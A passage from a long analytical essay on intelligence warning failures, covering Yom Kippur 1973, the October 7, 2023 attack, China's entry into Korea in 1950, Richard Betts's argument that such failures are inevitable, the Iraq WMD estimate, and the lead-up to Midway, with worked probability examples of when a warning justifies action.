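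Israel had also been through an alarm that spring, when reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Dayan and the chief of staff, General David Elazar, began preparing the army under a plan called Blue-White. Zeira thought war unlikely, and no war came. In the usual account, Israel spent heavily on a false alarm, and Zeira's judgment carried more weight in October as a result.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, which draws on official minutes, disputes part of this. It says that the spring measures were for the medium and long run, and that Israel called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, not because of the alarm. If so, the false alarm cost much less than people remember, although Zeira was still right about it. The article also says that Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft reached Egypt in April and met the Concept's condition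 about long-range air power. If the aircraft did arrive then, analysts had reason to drop the Concept six months before the war, and their keeping it is harder to excuse.

### The last week

King Hussein of Jordan had warned Prime Minister Golda Meir of an attack several weeks earlier. In the last days before the war, observers on both fronts saw the Egyptian and Syrian armies take up emergency positions, and Israel learned that Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast. On the night of October 4, Israel learned from an intercepted message that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Zeira later testified that the departures troubled him because he had no clear explanation for them, but he did not change his estimate.

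The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment* reports that analysts counted 100,000 Egyptian troops, 1,350 tanks and 2,000 artillery pieces at the canal. Israel had 450 soldiers in its canal forts, 44 artillery pieces and 90 tanks near the canal, and another 200 tanks a few hours away. "You can get a stroke just from the numbers," Dayan said.

On October 5 Military Intelligence sent out a review that listed many of these signs but still judged war unlikely. By then, five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. On Ikani's proposed scale, this was a failure of process as much as of analysis, because the analysts' correct judgment did not reach the political and military leaders who read the review.

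Zeira also had a way to test his estimate. Israel had planted listening devices inside Egypt, known as the "special means of collection" and still largely secret, and he told the Agranat Commission that they were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph's argument that faith in this technology misled Israel's leaders. Turning the devices on risked exposing them. Several scholars and former officers say that Zeira refused to take that risk until very late because he thought an attack unlikely, though he denies it. If they are right, he delayed testing his estimate because he trusted it, while leaders took the lack of alarming intercepts as reassurance.

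### What the leaders chose

Elazar put the regular army on high alert on October 5 and reinforced the front lines, even though Zeira had told him that war was extremely unlikely. In *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, Even (2019) considers this deliberate risk management but far from sufficient. Dayan approved the highest level of alert for the regular army and the air force but did not approve mobilizing the reserves. According to The Forward, a commander named Mendler was going over the plans for meeting an Egyptian attack, all of which depended on the reserves, when a caller told him that the cabinet had decided not to mobilize them.

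That night in London, Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the Mossad's director that the attack would come the next day. Israel's leaders now believed war was coming, and on the morning of October 6 they ordered a partial call-up of the reserves. To give the reserves the planned 48 hours, they would have had to issue the order by the afternoon of October 4.

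The leaders' mistakes on October 5 are hard to separate from the analysts', because the leaders were acting on an estimate that war was unlikely. Zeira later argued that he had reported the enemy's strength accurately and that this should have been enough to justify mobilizing. He was right about the numbers, but he had also told the leaders that Egypt did not intend to use those forces.

On October 6, the government rejected a preemptive air strike. Meir and Dayan later admitted they had feared losing the support of the United States, Israel's only ally. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, reports a fear that total mobilization would escalate the crisis, and a lingering belief that the Arab armies were only exercising. Chorev thinks Israeli leaders also delayed because they were confident that the regular army could absorb a first blow with acceptable losses. Better intelligence about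 Egypt would not necessarily have corrected this confidence, because it was a judgment about Israel's own army.

### When a warning is worth acting on

The Israelis had to decide whether war was likely enough to justify the cost of mobilizing. This is a different question from whether war was likely, and it has a simple answer if a response fully prevents the loss. Let *C* be the cost of responding, *L* the loss that the response would prevent, and *p* the probability of attack. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, and responding costs *C*. Responding is therefore the better choice when

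*p* > *C* / *L*

The ratio *C*/*L* is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a protective response is worth its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that mobilizing costs 1 unit and that an unprepared army would lose 50. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2 percent. An intelligence chief could fairly call a 3 percent chance of war "extremely low" even though the government should mobilize at that probability.

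Now suppose that only 1 percent of the enemy's troop concentrations lead to an attack and the other 99 percent are exercises. Analysts have chosen an indicator, perhaps the arrival of bridging equipment, that appears before 80 percent of attacks and 10 percent of exercises. In 10,000 concentrations they would see:

| | Attacks | Exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator appears | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
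| Indicator does not appear | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

When the indicator appears, the probability of attack is 80/1,070, or about 7.5 percent. This is well above the 2 percent threshold, so the army should mobilize. But 990 of the 1,070 alarms, more than nine in ten, are false.

Mobilizing whenever the indicator appears is worthwhile despite the false alarms. A government that does so spends 1,070 on mobilizing and loses 1,000 in the 20 attacks that come without the indicator, for a total of 2,070. A government that never mobilizes loses 5,000 in 100 surprise attacks.

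### Learning to ignore alarms

A commander never sees 10,000 cases. With these figures, the chance that ten alarms in a row are all false is about 46 percent. An officer could easily spend a career mobilizing for attacks that never come, and each time the people who had objected to the expense would look wise. People learn to ignore alarms, which is often called the cry-wolf effect, because they treat a run of false alarms as proof that the indicator is worthless, even though a good indicator could produce the same run.

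Sometimes, however, ignoring the alarm is correct. If an enemy brings bridging equipment to more of its exercises, the equipment becomes a weaker sign of attack. In this example, once it appears before more than about 40 percent of exercises, the probability of attack after an alarm drops below 2 percent and mobilizing is no longer worthwhile. Egypt's yearly maneuvers had this effect because they made preparations for an exercise and for an invasion look alike. An Israeli analyst who gave troop movements less weight after several years of exercises was reasoning soundly. The mistake was to keep treating everything as part of an exercise after signs appeared that an exercise did not explain, such as the departure of the Soviet families.

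The formula also omits several things that worried Israel's leaders:

- **Provocation.** Mobilizing can start the war it is supposed to guard against. If it carried a 5 percent chance of setting off a war that also cost 50, the threshold in the example would rise from 2 percent to about 7 percent, and the case for responding to the indicator would become very close.
- **Partial protection.** A response that prevents only half the loss has twice the threshold. One that starts too late and prevents a tenth of the loss has ten times the threshold, or 20 percent. Waiting for better evidence therefore raises the probability needed to justify acting.
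- **Repeated alerts.** The tenth mobilization may cost more than the first, because employers and families tire of them and an enemy can watch each one and learn from it. An enemy can also postpone an attack until the reservists have gone home.

Fear of provocation was a serious reason for Israel to hesitate, but it applied more to a preemptive strike than to calling up reserves. The partial protection reserves could provide was a reason to call them up early, which Israel did not do.

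### The Agranat Commission's remedies

The commission's findings forced Elazar to resign, and Meir and Dayan eventually resigned too. The commission also recommended removing Zeira and some of his senior officers.

The Agranat Commission proposed structural changes to prevent one agency's mistake from misleading the whole government again. Military Intelligence would lose its monopoly on national estimates, and the Mossad, the foreign ministry and the army's regional commands would do more analysis. The prime minister would get an intelligence adviser, and officers inside Military Intelligence would have more room to disagree. Zeira's successor set up a review department there, usually called the "Devil's Advocate", to argue against the prevailing view.

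These proposals dealt with analysis. They suited a case where five of six senior analysts had been right but nobody outside their agency had heard them. They dealt less with how much protection Israel should have when no warning comes.

### October 7, 2023

Fifty years and a day after the 1973 attack, Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence and killed more than 1,200 people in southern Israel. According to *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), senior defense officials had marked the anniversary by saying that Israeli intelligence had changed fundamentally since 1973.

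The military's own inquiry, released in February 2025, found a belief much like the Concept. DW reports that officers had assumed Hamas did not want war, and that this assumption led decision-makers to avoid steps that might have prevented the attack. The military had planned for a ground assault at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 routes.

Israel had obtained Hamas's plan, which Israeli officers called Jericho Wall, more than a year before Hamas attacked. Copple notes that officials in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, called it "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". But in July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's operations division, ordered preparations based on the plan, though nothing came of the order, according to Ynetnews. Finkelman concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised the attack as a drill, or if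 Israel mistook Hamas's preparations for a sign that it feared an Israeli attack.

By October 2023 Finkelman commanded the forces facing Gaza. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers received at least five warning signs the night before the attack and explained each one away. Military Intelligence read the activity as an exercise or as preparation for an Israeli move, according to an investigation quoted by Israel Hayom (2026). Finkelman had described almost exactly these two misreadings.

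One sign was that Hamas fighters had switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Earlier activations had always turned out to be exercises, according to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024). Accounts differ on how closely this one resembled them. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, found its agents had dismissed the cards because a similar number had been activated a year earlier. Israel Hayom describes far more cards across a wider area than before. If Israel Hayom is right, the officers had less excuse for assuming that night's activation was another exercise.

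Leaders also held back because they feared the consequences of acting. During the night, Finkelman said Israel had so far been cautious to avoid revealing its intelligence sources or causing an unintended clash through miscalculation. At 4:30 a.m. the head of the Shin Bet briefed his deputies on the signs. A team went south, but it was far too small to stop the attack.

Bar-Joseph, whom Milshtein quotes, thinks the failure of 2023 was different from that of 1973. In 1973 many officers inside Military Intelligence saw the danger and Zeira ignored them, but in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong, which Bar-Joseph blames on "intolerable conformity". But a study by IDA, an American defense research institute, found that Military Intelligence had both strategic and tactical warning of a large attack, and that numerous junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm. The two accounts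 are compatible if the people who disagreed were too junior to change the estimate. The Devil's Advocate department that Agranat's reformers wanted still existed in 2023, but it had not produced the open argument it was supposed to. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review among the military's findings.

More disagreement among analysts would not have solved the whole problem. In November 2025 a committee of experts led by retired general Sami Turgeman reported on the quality of the army's investigations. It found that army units already had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", and that "despite the warning, the necessary military actions were not taken", according to TRT World. Another inquiry, announced in The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*, examined what the army had done with the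 Hamas plan. Its head, Roni Numa, blamed the intelligence failure that night on reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Bar-Joseph had made the same complaint about the listening devices of 1973.

Most of these findings come from the army's and the Shin Bet's investigations of themselves, so much less has come out about the choices of elected leaders. In June 2026 Israel's High Court ruled that the State Comptroller, the government's auditor, had exceeded his authority in four planned reports on the attack, according to a Hebrew-language Ynet article (Bandel, 2026). Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister during the attack, opposed a state commission like Agranat's. On November 25, 2026, a newly elected parliament gave preliminary approval to a bill creating one, by 65 votes to 50, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill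 for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). The bill needs three more votes, and the commission would have a year to produce an interim report.

### Plans that do not wait for certainty

Copple sees the same institutional habits in 2023 as in 1973, an example of how reforms tend to decay, and draws a lesson for military planners. American doctrine has traditionally distinguished ambiguous warning, when an enemy is visibly preparing, from unambiguous warning in the last days before an attack. Copple once watched American officers try to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. They argued for more than 90 minutes and disagreed more at the end than when they started.

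Copple argues that a plan should not depend on something its planners cannot recognize. Planners who expect a clear signal treat its absence as safety, and an enemy who knows this can keep them waiting by adding a little contrary evidence, as Egypt did by releasing its reservists. Copple wants plans to take effect on ambiguous warning, when an enemy's forces are in a position to attack, even if there is an innocent explanation. The Pentagon recently switched to the terms "warning of war" and "warning of attack", which Copple considers an improvement, though they still leave room for wishful thinking.

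A rule like Copple's would produce many false alarms. Egypt could have forced Israel to mobilize every autumn just by holding its exercise. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Military Intelligence, has argued that Israel must judge its enemies' intentions as well as their strength, because otherwise it would always be on alert. Copple does not estimate what the extra alerts would cost.

Cheaper responses would reduce that cost. In the invented example, full mobilization costs 1 and is worth ordering above a 2 percent chance of attack. Suppose that moving some tanks and calling up a few key units costs 0.2 and would prevent a loss of 20. That step is worth taking above a 1 percent chance, so a government could take it on weaker evidence and repeat it more often. Elazar's alert of October 5 was such a step, but it did not give the few hundred soldiers on the canal enough support to hold off the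 first assault.

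## Korea, 1950, and Betts's argument that surprise is inevitable

In the fall of 1950 China revealed its intentions but hid its troops, the reverse of what Egypt did in 1973. It told the United States, through other governments, that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. They crossed anyway, and by mid-November some 300,000 Chinese soldiers were in Korea, at least three times as many as the American command in Tokyo expected to meet. The Chinese attacked late that month, drove the American-led United Nations force back about 200 miles, and took Seoul, the South Korean capital.

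North Korea had already surprised the Americans once that year, by invading the South on June 25. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) notes that the CIA had described the North's preparations for months. On June 20 the agency reported that the North could invade at any time. But officials in Washington believed that only Moscow could order an invasion, that such an order would start a world war, and that Moscow was not ready for one. The invasion came without a world war, yet analysts applied nearly the same reasoning to China in the fall.

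### China's threat

On September 15, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN force from Tokyo, landed troops at Inchon, near Seoul, and broke the North Korean army. Washington then let him cross the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, on condition that neither China nor the Soviet Union sent in major forces or clearly threatened to. George Marshall, by then secretary of defense, blurred this condition by telling him to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically".

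China sent its main warnings through K. M. Panikkar, India's ambassador in Beijing. *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (Cohen, 1988) describes his September 21 report as fairly mild and notes that it mentioned Chinese reluctance to start civil defense preparations. On October 3 he reported that Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, had told him China would intervene if American forces entered North Korea. Chinese and Soviet contacts had already told the British and Dutch ambassadors in Moscow much the same.

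Panikkar's message looks like the clear threat that MacArthur's orders described, but Washington did not treat it as one. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told reporters that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness". On October 6 a joint intelligence committee in Washington judged that China was now more able to intervene but might be bluffing. Cohen thinks historians have overstated the importance of Panikkar's message. American officials already assumed that China was helping North Korea, so they took the message to be about how much more help it would give.

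Some of the best warnings came from the Chinese Nationalists, who had lost the civil war and fled to Taiwan. Analysts discounted these warnings because the Nationalists wanted the United States to fear Communist China. Some Nationalist reports also turned out to repeat information that MacArthur's command had given the Nationalists earlier, so these reports could seem to confirm the command's intelligence without being independent evidence.

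On October 12 the CIA judged that full-scale intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided on global war. The analysts had read Stalin correctly. On October 8 he had told Mao Zedong that he could not supply the equipment and air cover Mao wanted, and asked him to avoid a large offensive against the Americans. But on October 13 China's leaders decided to fight even without Soviet help, and Stalin then agreed to provide some. By Rose's dates, China had not made its final decision when the CIA issued its estimate, so even a spy in Mao's office might have reported that the Chinese were undecided. Cohen dates the final decision earlier, to October 4.

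### The prisoners and the resumed advance

President Harry Truman met MacArthur on Wake Island on October 15. MacArthur told him there was little chance of a large Chinese intervention, and that if the Chinese tried to reach Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, "there would be the greatest slaughter". Chinese armies had begun crossing the Yalu River into Korea a day or two before. South Korean irregulars working for the CIA reported the movement that same day, but intelligence chiefs did not alert Truman or MacArthur.

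Some research supported MacArthur's confidence in air power. His analysts had questioned North Korean prisoners about their defeat that summer. A North Korean division needed more than 200 tons of supplies a day, and by early fall bombing had helped cut deliveries to as little as a tenth of that. The analysts also credited aircraft with more than half of the enemy's equipment losses. They expected bombing to do similar damage to the Chinese.

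The first Chinese attack began on October 25, and by early November it had destroyed several South Korean regiments and nearly wiped out an American battalion. Chinese prisoners described whole divisions in Korea. On October 30 MacArthur's intelligence chief, General Charles Willoughby, flew in from Tokyo, interviewed 16 of the prisoners and called them "stragglers". The CIA thought the Chinese might have come to protect the hydroelectric plants on the Yalu, which supplied power to Chinese industry. Meanwhile, American codebreakers read a Chinese order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which Army intelligence estimated was enough for 30 divisions.

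Practical problems made the prisoners' evidence harder to use. The Army had few interpreters, and a postwar study found that prisoners were too frightened to talk freely near the front and did so only at the highest level of command. China had also sent its men in as "volunteers" under special unit names, which confused the Americans about which divisions they were facing. Air reconnaissance concentrated on bombing targets, so the Eighth Army, the main American force in Korea, usually got only three or four photo reports a day.

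Around November 5 the Chinese broke off the fighting and disappeared into the hills. Their commander, Peng Dehuai, later wrote that he was feigning weakness to lure the enemy "deep into our areas". The Americans concluded that they had beaten the Chinese. Willoughby's staff, which had been alarmed in early November, grew hopeful again when prisoners said they had crossed the Yalu with less than two weeks' rations.

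Headquarters in Tokyo now expected to meet between nine and twelve Chinese divisions, or 70,000 to 100,000 men, but there were thirty divisions. The staff also compared a Chinese division with a North Korean one and found that the Chinese division had nine light howitzers instead of 40 artillery pieces, a third as many heavy machine guns, and none of the 200 trucks. They concluded that the Chinese would be easier to beat. But soldiers who walked at night and carried their supplies were difficult to bomb, and an army with no radios below the regiment gave American eavesdroppers little to intercept. The Chinese infiltrated and surrounded positions in the dark, which required little artillery.

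MacArthur resumed his advance on November 24. That same day, a National Intelligence Estimate reported that China could mount a large offensive but that there was no definite sign it had decided to. The Chinese attacked within three days.

### Analysts or leaders

Many people blame MacArthur for the disaster. Rose argues that MacArthur's staff came to accept his low opinion of Chinese soldiers without question. The Strategy Bridge's *Failure to Communicate* quotes a similar verdict, that the disaster was "completely predictable" and that a policymaker had wanted intelligence to support his views rather than challenge them.

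MacArthur's influence does not fully explain the failure, because analysts outside his command mostly did worse. The CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated fewer Chinese troops than Tokyo did, and the CIA kept to its power-plant theory, which MacArthur rejected. Washington depended on Tokyo for most of its basic facts, but Edmund Clubb, who headed the State Department's China office, argued for three weeks that China had large aims. He based this on China's domestic propaganda and Communist ideology, so an analyst in Washington did not need a secret source to reach the right answer.

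Cohen uses this evidence against the common view that leaders' refusal to listen explains most intelligence failures. He also finds that analysts had enough information for an accurate judgment, but not so much that it confused them, which counts against applying Wohlstetter's explanation of Pearl Harbor to Korea. In his account, Willoughby's staff made two analytical mistakes. They did not tell commanders how uncertain their count of Chinese troops was, and they badly underrated how well those troops would fight.

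Two defenses of the analysts deserve some weight. A CIA historian quoted by LAist says the agency provided strategic guidance, not tactical warning. This helps explain why it did not predict the date of the attack, but its error about China's aims was strategic. Thomas Patton, who worked on the subject until 1952, protested in *A Personal Perspective* (2002) that Rose's account was unbalanced and unfair even to analysts who had been wrong. Rose does rely heavily on hindsight.

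Leaders and analysts played different roles in the two main decisions. When the Americans crossed the 38th parallel, leaders had Zhou's explicit threat and could judge it for themselves, though most analysts agreed with their judgment. By late November everyone knew that Chinese divisions were in Korea, and analysts made the worst errors, misjudging their number and skill. Even then, Willoughby's staff acknowledged that China could reinforce its troops quickly and on a large scale. MacArthur did not need a better estimate to see that his plan would fail if China did so.

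### Betts's three obstacles

The political scientist Richard Betts would not expect to separate the two kinds of fault neatly. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that analysis and decision continually influence each other rather than happening in sequence, so an intelligence failure is also a policy failure. He gives three reasons for thinking that organizational reform cannot prevent such failures.

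1. **Ambiguity of evidence.** The facts usually support more than one reading. Chinese divisions on the Yalu could have been there to invade Korea or to guard the border.
2. **Ambivalence of judgment.** An honest analyst with ambiguous evidence has to hedge. The estimate of November 24 hedged in this way, and a commander who wanted to advance could find support in it.
3. **Atrophy of reforms.** Governments change their institutions after a disaster and then let the changes decay. The United States had developed excellent photo reconnaissance during the Second World War, but by 1950 it had almost none and had to train interpreters again.

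Betts regards many causes of error as dilemmas, in which reducing one risk increases another. In his later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, he separates these from two other kinds of obstacle, as Dujmovic (2007) explains in a review for the CIA's journal. "Outside enemies" are the adversaries themselves, and Peng's deception is an example of their work. "Innocent enemies" are organizational failings such as negligence and missing skills. The shortage of interpreters in Korea was one, and money could have fixed it. The dilemmas belong to the "inherent enemies", which are limits of the human mind and of intelligence work that remain no matter who does the job. They are Betts's main subject, and he thinks reformers spend too much of their effort on the innocent ones.

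### Six remedies and their costs

Betts examines six popular remedies and concludes that each either is impractical, because leaders have too little time, or helps but creates a new problem.

*Worst-case analysis* means planning for the most dangerous reading that the evidence allows. It would have helped in Korea, where planners expected to meet about twelve divisions and didn't ask what would happen if there were thirty. But it also produces more false alarms, which make forecasters less credible. Betts repeats a story about a British official who retired after 47 years in the Foreign Office's research department. Every year worried colleagues told him that war was coming, and he denied it each time. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right far more often than his colleagues, but his forecasts were useless in the two years that mattered. Betts also reports that Israel's chief of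 staff, David Elazar, complained that he had lost influence over intelligence officers after the false alarm of spring 1973.

Under *multiple advocacy*, people with different views argue in front of the leader, so that no agency can suppress a dissent. Clubb would have had a proper hearing. The political scientist Alexander George, who proposed the system, said it works only if the advocates are roughly equal in power, information and bargaining skill. Betts answers that nobody can arrange such equality by design. If somebody did, it would strengthen the wrong arguments along with the right ones, and a leader who is not an expert would still have to choose between experts and may well choose the view he already held. George Ball, a senior State Department official, put his case against escalating the Vietnam War to President Lyndon Johnson, who rejected it.

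Appointing a *devil's advocate*, as Israel did after 1973, protects the dissenter's career and guarantees that somebody will make the opposing case even when everyone agrees. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts how American officials tried to set up their own program. The Israeli advocate has sometimes been right. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, he disagreed with naval intelligence and argued that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had Iranian anti-ship missiles. But colleagues know the advocate is paid to disagree, so they can listen politely, record that they have considered the other side and go on as before, and they may then treat a real dissenter the same way.

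*Consolidation* puts scattered agencies under one authority so that somebody sees all the evidence. That would have addressed the problem at Pearl Harbor, where no one saw it all. But it also removes the rival offices that might catch a central mistake, a weakness of Israel's system in 1973. Betts matches each of the Israeli reformers' proposals to an institution that the United States already had, including the CIA, the State Department's intelligence bureau and a central office for national estimates. Even with these institutions, the United States had also failed to foresee the 1973 war.

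Another idea is to change the *incentives for analysts*. Intelligence work used to hurt an officer's chances of promotion in the American armed forces, so able officers avoided it. Betts considers this criticism valid, and the services had mostly fixed the problem by the early 1970s. Rewarding accuracy is harder, because an analyst can be right by luck. Punishment also distorts warnings, since analysts who expect it for missed attacks will warn about everything and those who expect it for false alarms will stay quiet. Politicians also disagree about what deserves a reward. When an American estimate on Iran's nuclear program contradicted earlier warnings, supporters of sanctions accused the analysts of bending to politics, while opponents praised them for no longer doing so.

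The last remedy is *training against bias*, which Betts calls "cognitive rehabilitation". Analysts learn about common errors and use methods that force them to compare explanations. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who took some 20 years to appreciate such methods fully, describes them in the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* as insurance against judgments that rest only on private reasoning and a boss's review. But knowing about common errors gives analysts limited protection. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* presents evidence that experts make the same mistakes as everyone else, and that their confidence can make the results worse. Training also reaches the wrong people if the worst errors are made by leaders, who have the least time for it. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he could never read all the intelligence relevant to his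 work.

Some of these remedies conflict. A government cannot fully consolidate its agencies and also keep them competing, and whatever balance it chooses, the next failure tends to make the other choice look better. FAS's *In Print Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) gives an example from Betts's later book. After the CIA found in 1994 that one of its officers, Aldrich Ames, was spying for Moscow, reformers wanted fewer people to see secrets, but after September 11 they wanted more sharing.

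Betts accepts some reforms. "What can be improved easily helps marginally," he writes in the book, and he adds that whatever would help more is difficult to improve. A friend and former colleague quotes the line in a review in The American Interest, calling Betts "the Eeyore of intelligence analysts" but finding it hard to show that he is wrong.

### Leaders who have the warning

Betts attributes the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. His 1980–81 article "Surprise Despite Warning" applied this to surprise attacks. Most major wars since 1939 had begun with one, and the victims had usually had substantial evidence beforehand. He argued that scholars had concentrated on collecting better warnings when the harder problem was getting governments to respond to the ones they had. He also argued that surprise is a matter of degree. The Americans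 in Korea expected Chinese resistance and a tough fight, but its scale surprised them.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 fits this argument better than Korea does. Charles Allen, then the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, issued a "warning of war" memorandum and took satellite pictures of the Iraqi buildup to the National Security Council on July 26. The George H. W. Bush administration took no action to stop the invasion, which came a week later. Wirtz uses this case to defend Betts in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024), according to excerpts on the blog Talentcel and Narcissism Research. Allen's warning was accurate, specific and early enough, so a lack of good intelligence cannot explain why the administration did not respond.

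Wirtz also discusses an explanation by Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott that puts more weight on personality. They compare Stalin before the German invasion of 1941, the American command in Korea and the Israelis in 1973. They find leaders and senior officers with a strong need for certainty, and in some cases paranoia or narcissism, who explained away evidence that did not fit. Stalin's case is the clearest. One historian has listed 84 warnings available to him, and his subordinates were afraid to press them.

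Personality is a less convincing explanation for Korea. MacArthur was overconfident, but the studies of bombing gave him reasons, and officials in Washington with very different personalities made similar mistakes. His boldness had also just worked at Inchon. A trait that appears in a commander's victories as well as his defeats is hard to use as a warning sign in advance. And if personality matters this much, choosing different leaders could prevent some failures, so "inevitable" looks too strong.

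### The opposite mistake over Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate stating confidently that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found none. Betts's *Two Faces of Intelligence Failure* (2007) contrasts this false warning with the attack the agencies missed in 2001.

Remedies for one of these errors can make the other more likely. After September 11, critics said analysts should have connected scattered pieces of evidence and been quicker to believe the worst. Analysts did both in the Iraq estimate. A rule such as "warn on weaker evidence" would have helped before September 11 but made the Iraq estimate worse. The American Interest's reviewer criticizes official inquiries in general for assuming that if analysts did one thing and failed, doing the opposite would have succeeded.

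This does not prove that the first failure caused the second. Suspicion of Iraq was older than September 11. In late 1998 United Nations inspectors had listed weapons that Iraq had not accounted for, and it still had not done so in December 2002, according to an analyst named Blair quoted in Outside the Beltway's *The Logic of Intelligence Failure*. Blair thought a strong presumption of guilt was understandable. People also disagree about who exaggerated the threat. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) explains that some critics blame the agencies, while others say White House pressure led intelligence chiefs to inflate it.

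Betts calls the estimate "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available" and puts most of the blame on poor collection. On this view, analysts can be wrong for good reasons. The reviewer agrees but faults the tone, because the estimate's managers removed the usual hedges and made it sound much more certain than its thin evidence allowed. That certainty is nearly the opposite of the ambivalence Betts describes in 1978, and readers had often asked for this kind of clarity.

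The analysts could also have changed their minds later. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and searched for almost four months. The reviewer argues that each day without a discovery should have reduced confidence that the weapons existed. How much depends on how well Iraq could hide them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst starts out 90 percent sure, and that if the weapons exist, inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding them in any month. The odds start at 9 to 1, and each month without a find multiplies them by 0.7. After four months:

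9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 2.2, or a probability of about 68 percent

If the analyst thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors have only a 5 percent chance of finding them each month, the probability that Iraq has weapons falls only to 88 percent. An analyst who believes the deception is clever enough can therefore learn almost nothing from a failed search. After a surprise, analysts are likely to take deception more seriously, and they are often right to do so. Peng had hidden some 200,000 men from the Americans in Korea. But Iraq's empty sites looked the same whether it was hiding weapons or had none.

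### What "inevitable" means

Betts's title, which continues "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable", could mean that some failures will always occur or that nobody can prevent any particular one. The evidence supports only the first. Suppose enemies attempt 20 surprise attacks over several decades, and warning defeats each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

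1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

If reforms raise the rate of success to 98 percent, the chance of at least one disaster is still about 33 percent. But the average number of disasters falls from 1 to 0.4, a reduction of 60 percent. A country that made this improvement could still suffer a disaster and wrongly conclude that the reforms had achieved nothing.

Betts's practical lesson is that governments should have a "tolerance for disaster", a phrase of his that appears in the seminar notes *Surprise Attack and Strategic Warning*. His 2007 book ends by advising governments that are pessimistic about how much they can know to be less ambitious in trying to control events. In November 1950 the Army's chief of staff, General J. Lawton Collins, proposed stopping five miles short of the Yalu. That would probably not have been enough, since the Chinese wanted to drive the UN force out of Korea. A more cautious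 plan would have kept the army in positions it could hold even if the estimate of Chinese strength was badly wrong.

An official who has failed could misuse Betts's argument by calling any mistake inevitable. Dujmovic says that Betts does not excuse intelligence officers and wants them to press policymakers for guidance and sometimes to "grab the lapels" of a leader who is ignoring bad news. The fair test is whether analysts reasoned well from the evidence they had, not whether they turned out to be right. By this test, the CIA's estimate of October 12 is partly defensible, because China may still have been undecided. Willoughby's dismissal of the prisoners as stragglers is not defensible, because other prisoners were describing whole divisions and he had no good reason to discount all of their accounts.

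A harder objection is that nothing could prove Betts wrong. If a warning fails, the failure confirms his argument, and if it succeeds, he can say that he never claimed all warnings fail. This is true of his broad thesis, and Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* concedes that scholars have no real theory of surprise to test. But some of his narrower claims can be tested. One is that victims usually have accurate warning signs beforehand, which Kahn denies for Pearl Harbor. Another is that leaders cause most major failures. Korea is partial evidence against that claim, because analysts made the worst errors in November.

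Betts's claim that reorganizing helps little is his hardest to test, because scholars have mostly studied failures. Finding ignored dissenters in nine out of ten surprise attacks would tell them little unless they also knew how often leaders ignore dissenters when no attack comes. The rate could easily be the same. Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, warned of important biases in such backward-looking case studies. Successes are also hard to count, because a warning that leads an enemy to call off an attack can look like a false alarm. A better test would compare failures with cases in which leaders acted on a warning, as Erik Dahl later did in disputing Betts's conclusion.

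## Warnings that led to action at Midway in 1942 and before the millennium

Six months after Pearl Harbor, four of the Japanese carriers that had attacked it sailed under the same admiral to attack Midway, an American base about 1,300 miles northwest of Honolulu. Three American carriers were waiting for them. On June 4, 1942, American dive bombers wrecked all four Japanese carriers, and the United States lost one carrier. Scholars often compare Midway with Pearl Harbor because some of the same intelligence officers worked on both and only the Midway warning succeeded.

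### How the Navy learned the plan

Three Navy units were working on JN-25, Japan's main naval code. One was in Washington, one had moved from the Philippines to Melbourne, and the third, Station Hypo, was in Hawaii under Commander Joseph Rochefort. In late May Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had succeeded Kimmel as head of the Pacific Fleet, told Washington that the Navy was intercepting about 60 percent of possible messages and decoding 40 percent of those, or roughly a quarter of the total.

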